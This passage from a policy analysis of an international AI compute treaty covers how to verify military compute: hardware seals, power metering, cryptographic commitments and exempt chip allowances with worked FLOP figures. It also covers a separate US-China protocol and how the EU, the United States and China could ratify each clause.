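The simplest methods deal with hardware. Inspectors confirm which machines a building contains and how they connect, and then seals, cameras and sensors show whether anyone has changed them. Harack and colleagues think most of these measures would not affect the host's security. Power meters need more care, because a meter that samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data the chip is processing. Totals over longer periods do not carry the same risk, and they still allow a good estimate of how much computing took place.

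Scher and colleagues suggest connecting a cluster's chips with low-bandwidth cables, which would make large-scale training impractical because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. This would suit armed forces that mainly run models bought from companies, because an inspector could check the cables without learning what the models do. But the method depends on current algorithms. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they do, slow cables will offer less protection.

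The most ambitious method would let a ministry prove what its chips had computed without showing the data to anyone:

1. Both sides inspect the ministry's data centre and then monitor it for tampering.
2. As the chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, so that a later check can confirm that nobody has changed the file.
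3. The ministry gives the commitments to its rival and keeps the data.
4. Later, it sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. The rival supplies secret tests.
5. Computers there compare the data with the commitments and run the tests. Both sides learn the result, and the centre deletes the data.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some leading chips that protects data during processing, or from new equipment on the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but that new features on the chips would take years to spread. They know of no existing system that meets the full standard, but think existing hardware could approximate it.

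A ministry would object most strongly to the neutral centre, because the ministry would have to send data there that it would not let an inspector read in its own building. Harack and colleagues accept that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The ministry could wait until a military operation had ended before sending the data, but its rival would then have to wait as long to learn whether the ministry had complied. Power totals and cable checks may be enough to verify a treaty that only limits the size of training runs, and nobody would then have to move a classified model.

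Some armed forces would refuse even to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues propose putting data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility, seal it and switch on its monitoring devices. The army could then take it anywhere, but would have to bring it back for inspection if it lost contact for too long. A rival could, however, set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out the container's position from when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. In one version, the containers would only run finished models, and all major training would take place at known sites.

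Signs of abuse would include broken seals, lost contact, power use inconsistent with the declared work, or data that do not match the commitments. Repeated repairs would also deserve attention, because each chip replacement is a chance to alter the machine.

### Allowing each party a fixed exempt quantity

*Each party may keep computing power equal to 32 H100 chips outside this treaty, for any purpose. Parties may not pool, lend or transfer this allowance.*

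A treaty could give each government a fixed allowance of exempt compute without defining "military". The government could keep a few machines that nobody may ask about, and the other parties would know the most compute that could be hidden from them. However, an allowance small enough to be safe may be too small to be useful.

The figure of 32 comes from the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in earlier examples, and that the chips run at half their rated speed.

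1. At that rate, one H100 performs about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second.
2. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, so one chip performs about 3.12×10²² operations in a year.
3. Dividing 10²⁴ by 3.12×10²² gives 32.03.

Thirty-two chips would therefore fall just short of the ceiling after a year. The margin is far too thin for a treaty, because better software could raise the chips' efficiency. At their full rated speed, which no real training run achieves, only 16 chips would stay below the ceiling. The MIRI draft already leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. But it applies the limit to each cluster, so a country may have many such clusters as long as it does not link them. A national allowance would have to cap the total across clusters.

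The result scales with the ceiling. The last column uses the New Carlisle ratio of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100.

| Training ceiling | Allowance at half speed | Allowance at full speed | Power for the half-speed allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 H100s | 16 H100s | 51 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 H100s | 160 H100s | 510 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 H100s | 1,600 H100s | 5.1 megawatts |

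With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance starts to look useful to a military. The half-speed figure is about 18 times the computing power of the US Navy's new machine. It would still be tiny compared with the equivalent of 250,000 H100s planned for Solstice, so the treaty would still cover large government projects.

Two things would shrink a safe allowance further. First, the MIRI draft has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, and a government that already had a good model would be more likely to improve it than to start again. Thirty-two chips would reach that ceiling in 37 days. A standard server has eight chips, and only three could run for a year without reaching it. Second, a government could let a run continue into a second year, so a drafter who wanted the limit to hold for three years would have to divide the allowance by three.

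A drafter should also subtract from the allowance any chips that inspectors could miss. If they could miss 1,000 H100s in a country, the half-speed allowance under the 10²⁶ ceiling should fall from 3,200 to 2,200. If the treaty cut its ceiling to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the allowance would have to fall at the same rate.

Without the ban on pooling, allies could combine their shares. If NATO's 32 members linked 32 chips each, they would have 1,024 and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

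Inspectors could partly check the larger allowances from outside the exempt site by capping its electricity supply. They would have to lower the cap as chips became more efficient. Abuse would appear as extra power use, or as a gap larger than the allowance between the chips sold into a country and its declared stock. Harack and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a perfect system monitors 80% of a state's hardware. They conclude that how much the other 20% matters depends on the treaty's political purpose.

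### Leaving military compute to a separate protocol

*This treaty applies to civilian clusters. The United States and China shall apply the Military Compute Protocol to their other clusters. If the protocol has not entered into force within two years, any party may suspend its duties under this treaty.*

A separate protocol would let the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, negotiate military access while other states joined the civilian treaty. It would also limit who received military secrets. The United States would give a list of its military clusters to China, but not to every government that had signed the civilian treaty.

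The closest existing template is one of the stages that Scher and colleagues propose on the way to their full agreement. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, along with the location and capacity of data centres. They would withhold the models' weights and algorithms. The two countries could start with that exchange and add inspections once each had checked the other's declarations against its own intelligence.

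The drawback is delay, because diplomats tend to settle the easier text first and the harder one may never follow. The sample clause therefore gives the protocol a deadline, but this also lets either power bring down the civilian treaty by refusing to finish the protocol. Russia, France, Britain, Israel and India would also be outside the protocol. They could all build military clusters without limits, and an American or Chinese company could rent them the chips.

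If either country moved chips from civilian to military sites during the talks, the civilian register would show them leaving, which would be an early warning. The treaty could therefore freeze such transfers until the protocol took effect.

### Whether states could ratify these clauses

All of these clauses would require new law, because none of the three jurisdictions has a register of AI chips. Even a treaty that excluded military compute would need new rules for civilian data centres.

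An EU member state could accept any of the clauses for its own armed forces, since Article 4(2) leaves national security to member states. The EU would probably have to join as well for the civilian provisions that overlap with its own law, such as reports on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its closest equivalent to a register is the reporting under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which covers the energy performance of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough to power roughly 300 H100s. The directive exempts centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so its reports could support only a treaty that excluded military compute. Member states that host American military clusters would also need an agreement with Washington. The INF Treaty raised the same issue, and the United States signed a separate agreement with the five European countries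 where Soviet inspectors would visit its missile bases.

In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president might revive the 2023 reporting duties by executive order, but compulsory inspections of private data centres would need a statute and a warrant procedure. If the government had to take over private chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that it use its constitutional power to take property for public use with fair compensation. Export rules would also need an exception for Chinese inspectors, like the one for chemical inspectors.

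The president has more freedom over the government's own clusters, because he decides what most agencies classify. But the Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear-weapon data by statute, so inspectors at Livermore would have to check El Capitan without seeing the weapons simulations it runs. The MIRI draft's remote deactivation might also conflict with NSPM-11, even though China could not trigger it without American consent. If they conflict, either the president would have to amend the memorandum or the drafter would have to exempt military sites from remote deactivation.

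An exchange of chip counts between the two powers might not need Senate approval. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or a new statute for commitments that limit American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. A ceiling on military training runs would probably count as such a limit, but an exchange of chip counts would not, because it doesn't restrict what either side can have or do.

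In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, including those that conflict with existing law. Civilian ministries could create a register of commercial data centres without changing the army's rules. Any measure that covered army clusters would need an order from the Central Military Commission and approval under the secrecy laws. The Chinese government would also insist on wording about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA's inspections in Taiwan, which rely on a three-way arrangement with the United States because Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

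| Scope clause | EU member state | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude military compute | Military rules unchanged; new civilian register | Military rules unchanged; statute for private inspections | Military rules unchanged; new civilian register |
| Cover all compute | New access and secrecy rules | Statute; NSPM-11 amended if the treaty includes remote locks | Military Commission order; secrecy approvals |
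| Declare sites, limit inspection | Government consent; access rules for contractors | President can declare most government sites; statute for contractors | Military Commission order; narrower secrecy approvals |
| Fixed exempt quantity | As for full coverage above the allowance | As for full coverage above the allowance | As for full coverage above the allowance |
| Separate protocol | Affected only if it joins or hosts American clusters | Data exchange possibly by executive agreement; ceiling by treaty or statute | Military Commission order |

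#### Reservations and implementing laws

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes a treaty duty when it joins. European governments could take the wording for one from Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. If France attached that wording to a compute treaty, France's declarations would become optional. The treaty should therefore forbid reservations to the scope clause and the register.

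A ban on reservations would not stop a legislature from creating an exemption later. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but Congress still gave the president the power to refuse inspections in its 1998 implementing act. A compute treaty could require each party to publish its implementing law before the treaty takes effect, so that the others can read it while they can still decline to join.

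Changing the treaty after it takes effect would raise further problems. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a training threshold immediately for up to 30 days, and the United States and China can amend the whole agreement for every party. Parliaments elsewhere would be reluctant to approve a text that two foreign governments could rewrite. American courts might also decline to enforce the changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court treated later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as political commitments rather than enforceable law. Congress would have to pass an implementing statute that includes a method for updating the thresholds.

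The treaty should also cover inspections that a party's domestic law allows it to refuse, with a clause such as: *If a party's domestic law prevents an inspection under this treaty, any other party may withhold equivalent access until the inspection takes place.* An American president could still close a data centre in Virginia to inspectors, but China could then close a comparable one, and the United States would lose information it had joined the treaty to get.
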